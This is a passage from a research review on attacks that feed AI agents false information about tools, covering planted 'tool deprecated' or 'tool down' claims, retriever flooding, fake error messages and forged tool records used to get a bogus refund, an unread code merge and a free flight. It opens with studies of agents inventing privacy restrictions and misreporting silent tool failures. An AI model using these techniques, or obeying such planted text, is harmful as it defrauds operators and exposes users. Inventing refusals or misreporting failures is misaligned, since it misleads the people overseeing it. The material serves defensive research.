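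**Safety refusals.** Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, tested whether agents tell users that a silent tool failure is a privacy or safety restriction. The tools reported success but returned an empty, null, malformed or nearly empty result. Under a neutral prompt, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models invented a restriction in only 1 of 396 valid runs. When Singh added a request to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted information, the models did so in 15 of 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 involved a medical-records tool. One agent said that privacy protocols prevented it from accessing a patient's allergy history, when the tool had actually returned nothing useful. The error is rare, but an operator who sees what looks like a proper refusal may not check for a broken tool.

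Singh also classified 56.6% of the runs under the neutral prompt as fabrication. That figure is hard to compare with the others because it includes replies such as "no transactions found" after an empty list, and in many real systems an empty list does mean that there were no transactions.

Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents had to act without writing out their reasoning first. Yin and colleagues found more hallucination in models with stronger reasoning, and also when they changed only the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, switching it on. The two studies used different tasks, so these results may not conflict. Yin and colleagues measured whether a model reported that it had no suitable tool, while Kaynar and colleagues measured whether it detected that a real tool had returned bad data. Reasoning may help a model detect an odd result and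 also make it more likely to attempt a call it can't make. No experiment covered here tested both effects on the same models.

The four proposed causes rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Proposed cause | What researchers varied | Open question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training rewards | Yin and colleagues kept the reward fixed and removed the reasoning step | Would rewarding a model for admitting that it lacks a tool prevent the rise during training? |
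| Ambiguous results | Kaynar and colleagues changed only the content of the failed result | Would repeating the call expose the problem? Too few agents tried |
| Prompts | Several groups added or replaced instructions while keeping the tasks the same | How often does the new wording make agents reject good results or skip useful tools? |
| Harness format | Gurram inferred the cause from logs and compared how often one model called tools under two formats | How far would a stricter format reduce fabricated results? |

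There are fewer specific numbers for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but "misaligned behaviour" is a broad category, so the figure doesn't measure how often Astra invents tool results. OpenAI also runs an internal hallucination test, but in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the card gives "barely any details" about it and omits even the number of items.

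### Why an attack test needs a clean baseline

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent omits 8% of needed calls in clean runs and 30% in runs where someone has injected a false claim about a tool. The effect of the injection is

30% − 8% = 22 percentage points.

The agent would have missed about 8 calls in every 100 anyway, so reporting the 30% miss rate alone would overstate the attack's effect by more than a third. The injection removed about 22 of the 92 calls the agent would otherwise have made, or 24%, assuming it never prompted the agent to make a call it would have missed. With 100 independent calls in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point effect would run from roughly 12 to 32 points.

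AgentDojo's benign utility measures only how often an agent completes its tasks when there is no attack, so a test of false beliefs about tools must separately count the tool calls the agent omits, both with and without the attack.

The clean runs must also use the same model, tasks, harness and prompt as the attacked runs. The harmless instruction that Paturi and colleagues tested raised the share of required calls that GPT-OSS 20B omitted by 22 percentage points. An experimenter who added that instruction only to the attacked runs could mistake its effect for a successful attack.

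Gurram's study includes a real comparison of this kind, although it concerns corrupted calls and not prompt injection. After an agent had written its first tool call, Gurram's software replaced one argument with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London. Gurram then compared 1,085 pairs of runs, each with the same task and model, once with the change and once without. The share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 286 pairs the agent failed only with the change, and in 47 it failed only without it, so the net effect was

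(286 − 47) / 1,085 = 22.0%,

with a 95% confidence interval from 18.4 to 25.5 points. The 47 pairs are a reminder that agents vary from run to run, and that one failure under attack proves little.

The baseline also helps identify models that only appear robust. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed at almost the same rate in clean runs (94.9%) and altered ones (95.4%). It rarely ran a tool, so there was usually no call to corrupt. Gurram had earlier credited it with rejecting 95% of the corrupted inputs. Similarly, an agent that seldom calls a tool can't lose many calls to a false claim that the tool is broken.

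Even a well-designed comparison can give the wrong result if the scoring is poor. When a panel of three language models judged the same 1,085 pairs by comparing answers with task descriptions, the estimated effect was only 2.5 points. The judges couldn't see which values the tools should have returned, and they marked most answers wrong in both conditions.

### Whether the agent could have found out

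Comparing an agent's behaviour with a clean baseline shows how much false information changed it, but not whether the agent ignored evidence that the information was false or never saw any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test should record whether a later tool call could have exposed the error before the agent relied on it, and whether the agent saw that evidence in time.

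Researchers tested models including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 by altering what tools returned in simulated shopping and airline tasks. They introduced a fault into a task only if the same model had already solved it without one and some permitted series of tool calls would reveal the truth in time.

In one type of fault, the airline's tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs:

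- In 17 of these, the agent had already seen evidence that the reservation was unchanged.
- In 27, it saw the evidence only after relying on the report.
- In 57, it never saw the evidence.

The agent relied on the report despite evidence against it in only the 17 runs. In the other 84, it didn't check or checked too late, which calls for a different remedy. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs and was misled in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't look it up in any of its 30 runs and was misled in all of them. GPT-5.6 Terra usually checked, but in 20 of 25 runs it did so only after using the false information.

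The interface influenced this behaviour. He and colleagues reran some of the tasks after removing a cue to read the reservation again. Agents relied on the false report in 76 of 115 runs with the cue and in all 115 without it, when none saw the contrary evidence in time. Anyone testing an attack should therefore keep such cues the same in clean and attacked runs, and report what they are.

Recording this evidence is especially important when an attacker falsely claims that a tool is unavailable. The output of a successful call is the most direct evidence against the claim, but an agent that believes the claim and skips the call won't see it. The experimenter has to establish separately that the tool was working and that the agent could call it. Otherwise, skipping the call might have been a sensible response to a real outage.

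## False claims that a tool is unavailable, broken or replaced

A false unavailability claim is a planted statement that a tool is missing, broken, deprecated or replaced when it is not. Researchers have placed such claims in three kinds of text.

| Where the claim appears | When the agent reads it | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another tool's description | Before it calls anything | Choose the attacker's tool over the one it now considers outdated |
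| Another tool's result | After it calls the attacker's tool | End the task, or call whichever tool the result recommends |
| A fake error message | After it calls the tool that returns the message | Follow the steps that supposedly fix the error |

In the main experiments the attacker publishes at least one tool.

### A tool that says the others are down

In *From Allies to Adversaries*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested claims in tool results with an attack system called ToolCommander. Their agents used tools from ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 real programming interfaces. A list that long doesn't fit in a model's context, so a program called a retriever shows the model only the few tools whose descriptions best match the user's request.

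The attacker can add a tool to the collection but doesn't know what else is in it. Three things then have to happen:

1. The retriever puts the planted tool on the short list.
2. The model calls it. The tool's description encourages this by presenting it as a system component that has to run before anything else.
3. The model acts on the result, which says that the other tools are unavailable.

The result also names a tool the attacker wants to promote. If that tool is on the short list, the agent is supposed to call it. If it isn't, the result includes an instruction to end the session, so the user gets no answer. In one example, a user asked for a YouTube video's title, length and comments. The agent had three other YouTube tools on its list, but it called the planted tool first, apologised that the system was unavailable, and gave up without trying the others.

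The model doesn't always call a tool that the retriever lists. Wang and colleagues compared their method with PoisonedRAG, an attack designed for document search, in a test where the planted tool was meant to collect users' requests. On unseen YouTube requests, PoisonedRAG got its tool listed more often (63% against 42%) but collected the request less often (11% against 37%). PoisonedRAG's descriptions closely resemble the user's request, which helps the retriever find them, but the model seems to choose the tool that looks most appropriate for the job.

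In ToolCommander, the attacker first plants tools that record users' requests, then improves the attack by adjusting the description of a disruptive tool to match those requests.

### What the 100% success rate covers

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on requests containing the words "YouTube", "email" or "stock". They tuned the planted tool on 40% of the requests and tested it on the remaining 19 about YouTube, 46 about email and 48 about stocks. They ran each test three times.

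With ToolBench's own retriever, the reported denial-of-service rate for GPT-4o mini on unseen requests was 100% for all three topics. This doesn't mean that the attack stopped every request. Wang and colleagues counted an attempt only when the model had called the planted tool and the promoted tool was missing from the short list. On YouTube requests, GPT-4o mini called the planted tool 38.6% of the time, or in 22 of 57 runs. The share of all requests that the attack stopped was therefore

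38.6% × m × 100%,

where m is the fraction of those 22 runs in which the promoted tool was missing. Since m can't be more than 1, the attack stopped at most 38.6% of requests. The true share must be a little lower, because Wang and colleagues also report a success rate for runs in which the promoted tool was present, so m was less than 1.

This upper limit varies considerably with the retriever. With Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, GPT-4o mini called the planted tool for 63% of unseen YouTube requests, 68% of email requests and 90% of stock requests.

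These figures assume that the attacker can inspect the retriever's internal parameters. With that access, the attacker can add a string of characters to the tool's description and adjust the string until the retriever rates the tool as a close match for the target requests. When Wang and colleagues removed this access and filled the description with the text of the target requests instead, the attack became much weaker, as the results for GPT-4o mini with the ToolBench retriever show. The "ceiling" is the call rate multiplied by the stop rate.

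| Unseen requests | Attacker can inspect the retriever: called planted tool / then stopped / ceiling | Attacker cannot inspect it: called planted tool / then stopped / ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube | 38.6% / 100% / 38.6% | 5.3% / 0% / 0% |
| Email | 46.4% / 100% / 46.4% | 26.1% / 5.6% / 1.5% |
| Stocks | 55.6% / 100% / 55.6% | 18.8% / 27.8% / 5.2% |

As expected, the retriever listed the planted tool less often when the attacker knew less about the retriever. GPT-4o mini also became less likely to stop after calling the tool, which is harder to explain because the retriever has no part in that decision. The numbers are small, and the 5.3% for YouTube is one request in 19.

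The stronger version of the attack, which tunes the planted tools with access to the retriever, is also easier to detect. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. It averaged 267 for these tools, 16 for planted tools made without access to the retriever, and 13 for ordinary tools. A perplexity filter would therefore catch many of the tools from the stronger attack but miss most of the others. Randomly swapping 5% of the characters in the input cut GPT-4o mini's stop rate on the tuning requests from 100% to 21%, but also interfered with retrieving legitimate tools.

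### Giving up or switching

Given the same false claim, GPT-4o mini mostly stopped, while Llama 3 more often called the promoted tool. On the tuning requests, when the promoted tool was on the list, Llama 3 called it in 100% of cases for YouTube and email and 67% for stocks. GPT-4o mini called it in 100% of cases for YouTube, 83% for email and 22% for stocks.

Llama 3 had lower denial-of-service rates on unseen requests (36%, 56% and 3%), but this isn't good evidence that it rejected the claim. Wang and colleagues observed that it tended to choose the promoted tool instead of stopping. Since they calculated these rates only from runs where that tool was missing from the list, Llama 3 was apparently trying to call a tool it didn't have. Qwen2 called the planted tool for only 14–16% of unseen requests, but usually stopped when it did.

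ToolCommander doesn't isolate the effect of the false claim. The planted result also contains orders to use a particular tool or end the session, and a warning not to call the planted tool again. An agent could obey these orders without believing that the other tools were down. The harness's own instructions to give up and restart if tool calls kept failing may also have contributed. A test of belief alone would use a planted result that contains only a report of an outage, in a harness without instructions to give up.

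To the user, a refusal caused by planted text looks like an ordinary outage. The harness's log can help an operator tell them apart. If the agent learned of an outage by trying a tool, the log contains a failed call to that tool. In the YouTube example, the log would contain no calls to the three supposedly unavailable tools.

### A description that calls the original tool deprecated

An agent reads a tool's description even if it never calls the tool. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit of 31 attacks on agents that use MCP, includes three kinds of misleading description used against existing tools. One said the original tool was deprecated and directed the agent to the attacker's replacement. Another advertised the attacker's tool as the best available. The third, called a shadowing attack, tried to change how the agent used someone else's tool. Guo and colleagues ran each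 attack ten times per tool and counted a success if the agent used the malicious tool or produced the result the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Weather tool | Fetch tool | Server-search tool | "Use tool" function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tool is deprecated | 100% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Attacker's tool is the best | 70% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Shadowing | 80% | 70% | – | – |

The deprecation claim did best overall, with 35 successes in 40 runs compared with 29 for the "best tool" claim, but the "best tool" claim did better on the fetch tool. If the runs are treated as independent, the overall gap of 15 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 32, so it could be due to chance. The results also don't show which models are most vulnerable, because Guo and colleagues broke them down by tool and didn't name the model.

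Some of these successes would probably have happened without any false claim, since an agent with two tools for the same job has to choose one. Elsewhere in MCPXKIT, a malicious tool succeeded in 50% of runs when its description was ambiguous and similar to a legitimate tool's. If that is a fair baseline, the deprecation claim added about 30 to 50 percentage points. A proper control would offer the agent both tools with equally neutral descriptions and count how often it picked each.

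A description can also suggest that a working tool can't be used until the agent has done something else. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a case in which the user only asks the agent to read a channel. A malicious tool is described as a compliance check, and the agent decides that it needs clearance before reading. The tool copies the channel's history to the attacker's server and returns a fake approval, and the agent then continues the user's task. ToolCommander similarly gets its planted tool called by describing it as something the other tools depend on.

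How much influence these descriptions have depends on the software. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) considers a tool whose description claims the highest priority so that the tool runs first and records everything the user does. In a vulnerable coding assistant, the model accepts the claim and runs the tool before legitimate ones. A secure assistant ignores priority claims in descriptions and asks the user before allowing any logging.

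Attackers can also get an agent to choose a competing tool without making any checkable claim about the original, such as that it is deprecated. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) presents an attack that repeatedly rewrites the competing tool's description based on which tool the agent chose last time, and uses perplexity to keep the wording natural.

### Fake errors and fake replacement notices

A fake error is the most direct way to influence the agent's decision, because models are supposed to respond to errors. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with real tools running over MCP. In their "false error" attack, the agent calls a tool for an ordinary task, such as looking up a medical paper, and the tool returns an error. The error message says that to get the result, the agent must follow further instructions, such as changing a phone number in a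 file or ending a running process.

The agents carried out the harmful instruction in 39.2% of cases on average. The message contains both a false statement about the tool and an order, and the attack counts as successful only if the agent obeys the order. An agent that believed the error and only told the user that the lookup had failed would count as having resisted, so the figure doesn't measure how often models believe a fake error.

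Another attack in the benchmark is closer to a pure unavailability claim. A tool returns a message saying that it is no longer available and that another tool, which also belongs to the attacker, has replaced it. The replacement does the user's task but has an extra field for the name of the model calling it, and the attack succeeds if the agent fills it in. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a tool with the same extra field but no replacement notice, which shows how readily each model gives its name without the notice.

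| Model | Obeyed the order attached to a fake error | Followed the replacement notice and gave the name | Gave the name with no notice involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 75.0% | 98.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.9% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.3% | 76.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.9% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 42.5% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.9% | 8.8% | 62.5% |
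| Average of all ten models | 39.2% | 53.8% | 76.5% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed the order in a fake error, but followed the replacement notice three times out of four. A likely reason is that the order was unrelated to the user's request, while the replacement tool appeared to be the way to complete it. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 90% of these runs, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong. Training a model to ignore unrelated instructions in tool results may therefore do little against a false claim that fits the task.

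The 75% figure is an imperfect measure of how easily agents are fooled. The agents in this test had no legitimate tool for the job, so following the notice was their only way to complete it. Developers do retire tools and direct people to replacements, and a genuine notice might look the same. The notice also told the agent to use the new tool, rather than only saying that the old one was gone. It would be more revealing to keep a working, legitimate tool on the list and see whether the agent tried it.

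In another of the benchmark's attacks, Zhang and colleagues did include an honest tool, alongside a copy whose description called it the best tool in the world and contained a request for the model's name. Although GPT-5 strongly resisted orders in tool results, it used the copy and gave its own name in 86.3% of cases, compared with 25% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 5% for GPT-4o mini.

Fake errors can also make an agent try to use a tool that doesn't exist. Guo and colleagues describe a weather tool that returns an error with instructions for the agent to verify its identity using an administrator tool that isn't installed. In their tests, attacks through tool results, which also contained instructions, succeeded in nine of ten runs.

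### Tools that really are missing from the agent's list

An attacker who can publish many tools can hide the real ones without making any false claim about them. Jawad and Brunel (2026) did this in *ToolFlood* by filling the short list of tools available to the agent with the attacker's tools, so the agent correctly believes that it has no others.

The attack exploits the way a retriever compares texts. The retriever converts the user's request and every tool description into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. It then returns the k closest tools, with k = 5 in most of the tests. For a request q, the attacker's tools take all five places when

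a₅(q) < b₁(q),

where a₅ is the distance from the request to the fifth-closest attacker tool, and b₁ is the distance to the closest real tool. So the attacker needs five tools that are each nearer to the request than any real one.

To avoid writing five tools for every possible request, Jawad and Brunel had a language model write thousands of tool descriptions, each meant to suit a group of similar requests. A program then picked descriptions one at a time, always choosing the one that covered the most requests that still had fewer than five attacker tools nearby. The attacker had no access to the real retriever or the list of real tools, so distances between requests and descriptions were estimated with a different embedding model. Even a model with only 22 million parameters worked well.

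In a catalogue of 11,759 tools, the attack needed 145 planted tools on average, or 1.2% of the catalogue. These took all five places for 91% of unseen requests. The agent called a planted tool in 94.6% of cases with GPT-4o, 95.0% with GPT-5-mini and 96.1% with GPT-4o mini. When Jawad and Brunel added 200 tools without matching them to the target requests, agents called one of these in at most 1% of cases.

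Flooding the list rarely led agents to call no tool at all. In a version with 100 planted tools, the share of requests for which the agent called no tool rose from 2% to 7% for GPT-4o and from 0.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o mini. Jawad and Brunel count these cases as failures of the attack, but the user still gets no help from a real tool.

Meta's prompt-injection filter, Llama Prompt Guard, made no difference because the planted descriptions contain no instructions. The most effective defence limited each publisher to two tools on the short list. The planted tools then never took all five places, and GPT-4o called a planted tool for 41.4% of requests, down from 84.8%. In this test, the attacker published everything from one account. An attacker with three accounts could fill all five places again, so the limit is useful only if extra accounts are hard to get.

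The retriever has left the real tool off the list, so the agent can't expose this attack by calling that tool, as it could with a false claim. The agent needs a way to look up a known tool by name in the full catalogue, or the operator has to keep important tools on the list for every request.

### Whether the attacker needs a careless marketplace

One could reasonably object that these experiments give the attacker too much access. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ToolCommander needs a relatively open or minimally vetted platform. An attacker could not add 145 tools to the catalogue of a company whose agents use only twenty, all written or reviewed by its own staff.

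But open catalogues are common. Jawad and Brunel list the official MCP Registry, Smithery, Glama, mcp.so and OpenAI's GPT Store as places where the attack is realistic. Publishing there takes little more than a free GitHub account or a cheap domain name. By default, these catalogues don't vet identities, limit how many tools someone can add, or review a tool's contents before listing it. They typically remove an abusive tool only after an agent has used it.

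Vetting makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. A reviewer can establish who published a tool, but the retriever uses only the tool's description, and a verified publisher can write one that closely matches popular requests as easily as an anonymous publisher can. Attackers can also take over trusted accounts. Jawad and Brunel cite two incidents at npm, a large repository of JavaScript software. In September 2025, a worm used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their usual names. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the release system of the TanStack project and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all with valid proof of origin. Neither incident involved false claims about an agent's tools, and Jawad and Brunel stress that the incidents show such takeovers are possible, not that they are common.

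A publisher can also pass review with a useful, harmless tool, then remotely change its description after people install it. Guo and colleagues call this a rug pull, and it succeeded in eight of their ten runs. Reviewing tools only at publication won't catch this attack, so a harness would have to detect when a description changes and ask for approval again.

Asking the user to approve each call offers some protection. *Spoofing the Toolbox* shows that Cline, a coding assistant, displays the server's name, the tool's name and the tool's description before it runs an MCP tool. An alert user might question a weather tool whose description says that a competing tool has been retired. But the user sees this information only after the agent has chosen the tool, and a well-written description gives them little reason to be suspicious.

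The objection is strongest for claims about a single, well-known tool in a small, fixed list. In that case, the attacker can't add a tool and has to rely on the content the agent reads.

### Claims in web pages and emails

None of these four groups tested a bare false statement about a tool in a web page or email. Guo and colleagues did compare instructions planted in web pages with instructions in tool results, and concluded that tool results work better, perhaps because the model treats them as already checked by the system. In their overall ratings, the success rates were 80% for web pages and 90% for tool results, a difference of one run in ten.

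The closest evidence from newer models is Xiao's experiment with fabricated compliance warnings, in which the attacker didn't need to publish a tool. However, compliance warnings and claims about a broken tool may not be equally persuasive, because an agent can often check with one call whether a tool works but can't settle a legal question that way.

The age of the models is another limitation. The most capable ones in these tool experiments, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025, and ToolCommander's date from 2024. GPT-5's results also show that a single score can't describe a model's resistance to all of these attacks. A useful test on current models would give the agent a working tool and place the same false outage report, without any instructions, in an email, a tool description and a tool result. It would then compare how often the agent called the tool with and without the report.

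An attacker who wants an agent to mistake an emailed outage report for a real error has to imitate the record of a failed tool call, much as Choi and colleagues imitated the record of a successful one.

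## Forged evidence that a tool has already answered

A forged tool result gives an agent a fake answer, whereas a false report that the tool is broken leaves the agent without the information it needed. The planted text imitates the record of a call and its output, and the agent continues as if it had made the call itself. In 2023, researchers first used a fake answer to make a chatbot drop one task and start another. Later that year, they found that a fake answer could do damage with an agent even without a new task.

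### Fake completion

In spring 2023, a training course that OpenAI helped make advised developers to put delimiters around untrusted text so that the model would treat it as material to work on. *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) showed that this doesn't work. An attacker can type the same delimiters into the text, although a developer can prevent that by removing them from the text or using random ones. An attacker can also ignore the delimiters. Willison gave the model a sentence about owls to summarise, followed by a ready-made summary and a request for a poem about a panda. The model wrote the poem, apparently because the summary made the first task look finished.

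Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, called this trick fake completion and measured it. If x is the text the model is supposed to work on and s is the attacker's order, a plain injection gives the model

x ‖ s,

where ‖ means that one piece of text follows another. Fake completion gives it

x ‖ r ‖ s,

where r is a fake answer to the original task. An attacker who knows the task can write an answer that fits it. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know, and used a generic statement that the task was complete.

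The experiments used seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, each as both the user's task and the attacker's. This gave 49 pairings, each tested on 100 examples. On GPT-4, the average score on the attacker's task was 0.62 with a plain injection, 0.65 when the text also told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and 0.70 with fake completion. Most scores measure accuracy, but two tasks use measures of text overlap, so the averages only roughly match the share of attacks that worked. The fake answer modestly improved an attack that already succeeded more than half the time.

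Liu and colleagues tested ten models of the time and found that larger ones tended to be more vulnerable to an attack that combined fake completion with other tricks.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) applied fake completion to agents, crediting the technique to Willison. Its version kept both the false statement that the task is complete and the order to do something else. The order has since become the less effective part. When Choi and colleagues tested 935 planted orders against an agent built on GPT-5.2, only 0.2% succeeded. A forged tool result can work without an order, because the user's own request already leads the agent to the harmful action.

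### A forged date at an imaginary bookstore

Donato Capitella, a consultant at the security company WithSecure, demonstrated this on a chatbot he built for an imaginary bookstore. Pilkey (2023) summarised the work for the company that November in *Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents*. Sarig (2024) retold it the following February in *Manipulating LLM Agents* without naming Capitella or WithSecure, so some readers may know it only as a bookstore example from unnamed researchers.

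The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and used a format called ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a "thought", and the harness returns each tool's output as an "observation". These labels are ordinary words, so anyone who can type into the conversation can type them too.

The chatbot had four tools, which listed a customer's orders, returned the current date, returned the refund policy and paid refunds. The policy allowed refunds only for unshipped orders placed more than two weeks earlier. The chatbot's instructions told it always to check the current date with the tool and not to trust the customer for it.

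When Capitella honestly asked for a refund on a week-old order, the chatbot looked up the order, the policy and the date, and refused. He then tried to supply a false date in two ways:

- He stated a date in the conversation. The chatbot refused to accept it.
- He added an imitation of a call to the date tool, with a date in late November as its output. The chatbot skipped the real call and used the forged date.

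His forged order list marked an already delivered book as unshipped, gave it an earlier order date and changed its price from $7.99 to $7,000.99. The chatbot skipped the real list and refunded $7,000.99.

The two attempts with the date suggest that the form of the false information mattered, since the same person supplied it both times. This is weak evidence, because Capitella showed single conversations rather than repeated trials. It also seems to conflict with Bronder's later experiment, in which Claude Opus 5 accepted a false record about as often in ordinary text as in a tool result.

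The instructions probably explain the difference. Bronder told the model to treat the records as available context, so the model had no reason to prefer one form to another. Capitella's chatbot had a rule about where the date should come from, which a forged record of the date tool appeared to satisfy but a date typed by the customer did not. An instruction to check something with a tool may therefore stop an agent from accepting an unsupported claim but not from accepting a forged tool record.

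The harness looked for tool calls only in the model's output, and the forged call was in the customer's message, so no tool ran. In a different attack, Capitella got the model to repeat a refund request that he had written. The harness would treat that request as a real call because it was in the model's output. An operator reading the log would find an unwanted call after this second attack, but after a forged result the operator would have to notice that a call is missing.

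As the chatbot's user, Capitella could write directly into the conversation, which many attackers can't do. WithSecure suggests that an outsider could instead plant text in a book review for the chatbot to fetch, but the study doesn't demonstrate this.

### A pull request merged unread

Choi and colleagues showed in July 2026 that an outsider can do it. Their attacker only submits a pull request to a public software project. The attack on Claude Code went as follows:

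1. The attacker opens a pull request whose code adds a script to a website's login page. In the demonstration the script merely displays the visitor's cookies, but a real attacker could use one to steal them.
2. The attacker writes a description that includes an imitation tool record. The imitation makes the description tool's output appear to end early. A fake call to the code tool follows, with a fake result that shows a sensible change to the login page, one that hides a password as the visitor types it.
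3. A developer asks the agent to view the pull request and merge it if it looks good.
4. The agent fetches the description. The harness has made one call, but the text now appears to record two.
5. The agent looks up the related issue, summarises the fake change and concludes that the pull request looks good. It doesn't fetch the real code.
6. The agent asks to run the merge command. The developer approves it, and the script becomes part of the project.

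The agent's skill as a code reviewer made no difference, because the malicious code never entered its context. The attacker didn't have to disguise the harmful code to get it through review, as someone submitting it in the ordinary way would, and only had to invent a change that a competent reviewer would accept.

Fake completion replaces the user's task with the attacker's. This attack, like other agent data injections, leaves the user's task in place.

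Choi and colleagues confirmed the vulnerability in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The three agents record tool calls in different formats, such as tags in Claude Code and line breaks in Codex. An attacker has to know the format well enough to imitate it, but these formats are hard to observe because the vendors' servers apply them. Choi and colleagues recovered them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to disclose or do something it is supposed to refuse. They describe server-applied formats as the hardest kind to obtain, since a jailbreak may fail. Keeping the format secret is still weak protection, because one person who extracts it can share it with others.

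Choi and colleagues reported the problems to the vendors before submitting the paper, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports. The paper describes no fix by any of the three, and none appears to have announced one since. Vendors can change a server's format or retrain a model without announcing it, so current versions may behave differently from those tested in the paper.

### Why the approval prompt didn't help

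All three agents ask for permission before running a shell command, so the developer had a chance to stop the merge. In the Claude Code demonstration, the approval prompt showed the merge command and a description that gave only the pull request's number. It didn't show the code or explain why the agent considered the code safe.

The developer could also read the agent's account of its review, but that account described the fake change. The prompt was accurate but gave the developer little useful information. Neither the prompt nor the account drew on the harness's log, which would have shown that the agent never fetched the code.

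In another attack by Choi and colleagues, the attacker posted a comment on a bug report. Inside it was a fake second comment that appeared to come from the project's maintainer and recommended a software package. Claude Code then asked for permission to install the package "as suggested by maintainer". The attack forged the name of a comment's author rather than a tool call, but it shows the same weakness. When the model explains an action to the person who has to approve it, it can present a false belief as a reason to approve.

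Willison's more familiar objection to approval prompts is that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep the agent safe. Fatigue makes matters worse, but this attack worked without it, because even a fully attentive developer would have found nothing wrong in the approval prompt. To detect the attack, they would have had to open the pull request outside the agent and read the code, which, as Choi and colleagues point out, defeats the purpose of asking an agent to review it.

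### A flight booked without a payment

A forged result can also make an agent believe that someone has paid. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes how a customer could use a forged payment record to get a free ticket from Varda, an AI travel agent.

Amit, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, calls Varda fictional but representative of real designs. The article gives exact prices and identifiers, as if from a working copy, but it doesn't say that Akamai built one, name the underlying model, or report a success rate. The case is therefore best read as a worked example of how the attack would proceed, not as evidence that anyone has obtained a free flight.

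Varda normally searches for flights, takes payment for the one the customer picks and then issues the ticket. Its instructions forbid confirming a booking without a successful payment on record. The booking tool also requires a transaction identifier, which normally comes from the payment tool.

The attacker prepares by studying how Varda behaves. Its refusals give away its rules, and an ordinary booking shows what a successful payment record looks like. The attacker then searches for a flight, which costs $602.24 in Amit's example, and adds two forgeries to the conversation:

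- A payment result that shows an approved charge of $602.24 and an invented transaction identifier.
- A message in Varda's own voice that accepts the payment and announces that the booking will go ahead.

When the attacker asks for the ticket, Varda finds what looks like a payment in the conversation and calls the booking tool. The flight server can't look up payments, so it accepts the invented identifier and confirms the booking.

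The attack works only if Varda accepts the forged record and the flight server accepts the identifier without checking it. The bookstore had the same weakness, since its refund tool paid out about $7,000 for an $8 book. In both systems, the designers left a financial check to the model, so a forged record was enough to bypass it.

The second forgery is role spoofing, because it attributes the attacker's words to the agent. Amit doesn't test whether this forgery was necessary, or whether Varda would have refused a customer who simply claimed to have paid. The bookstore chatbot is the better case for comparing a bare claim with a forged record.

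Amit suggests that an attacker could also plant the forgeries in a web page that Varda reads while planning a trip. That would be harder than the article implies. Because the forged payment has to match the price of the chosen flight and the flight offer expires, Amit concludes that the attacker can't prepare everything in advance. A customer in a live conversation can fill in the price at the last moment, but someone writing a web page would have to guess which flight the user would choose.

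### What the missing call was for

In all of these cases, the agent skips a tool call because the call appears to have been made already. The harm depends on what the call was supposed to do.

| Effect | Example | The agent's mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A skipped check | The pull request | It approves code that it hasn't read |
| A false value in a correct procedure | The $7,000.99 refund | It applies the refund policy to an order status, date and price that the attacker invented |
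| A past approval that never happened | The flight | It treats a condition as met because of a payment that nobody made |

When the agent skips a check, the fake result only has to be unremarkable. The attacker could have shown it any harmless change to the login page, because the damage came from the real code that the agent didn't read.

A false value works differently, because its content determines what the agent does. The bookstore chatbot could have followed every step of the policy correctly and still paid the wrong amount. A reviewer would see no error in its reasoning and would have to compare the price with the store's own records to find the mistake. The forged date is an example of both problems, since the chatbot skipped a check and relied on a false value.

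A forged approval is harder for an agent to test than a forged file or date, which it can usually fetch again easily. The agent can't safely repeat a payment, so it needs a separate way to look up what has already happened. Varda had one because its payment server also offered tools for retrieving and listing payments, but none of its reported rules required it to use them before a booking.

The same reasoning would apply to approval by a person, such as a forged record that a manager had signed off on an expense, but none of these demonstrations includes such a case.

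### How often forged results work

There is no general success rate for forged tool results. Capitella showed individual conversations, the Varda example is fictional, and Choi and colleagues showed that the pull-request attack works on three coding agents but did not report how often.

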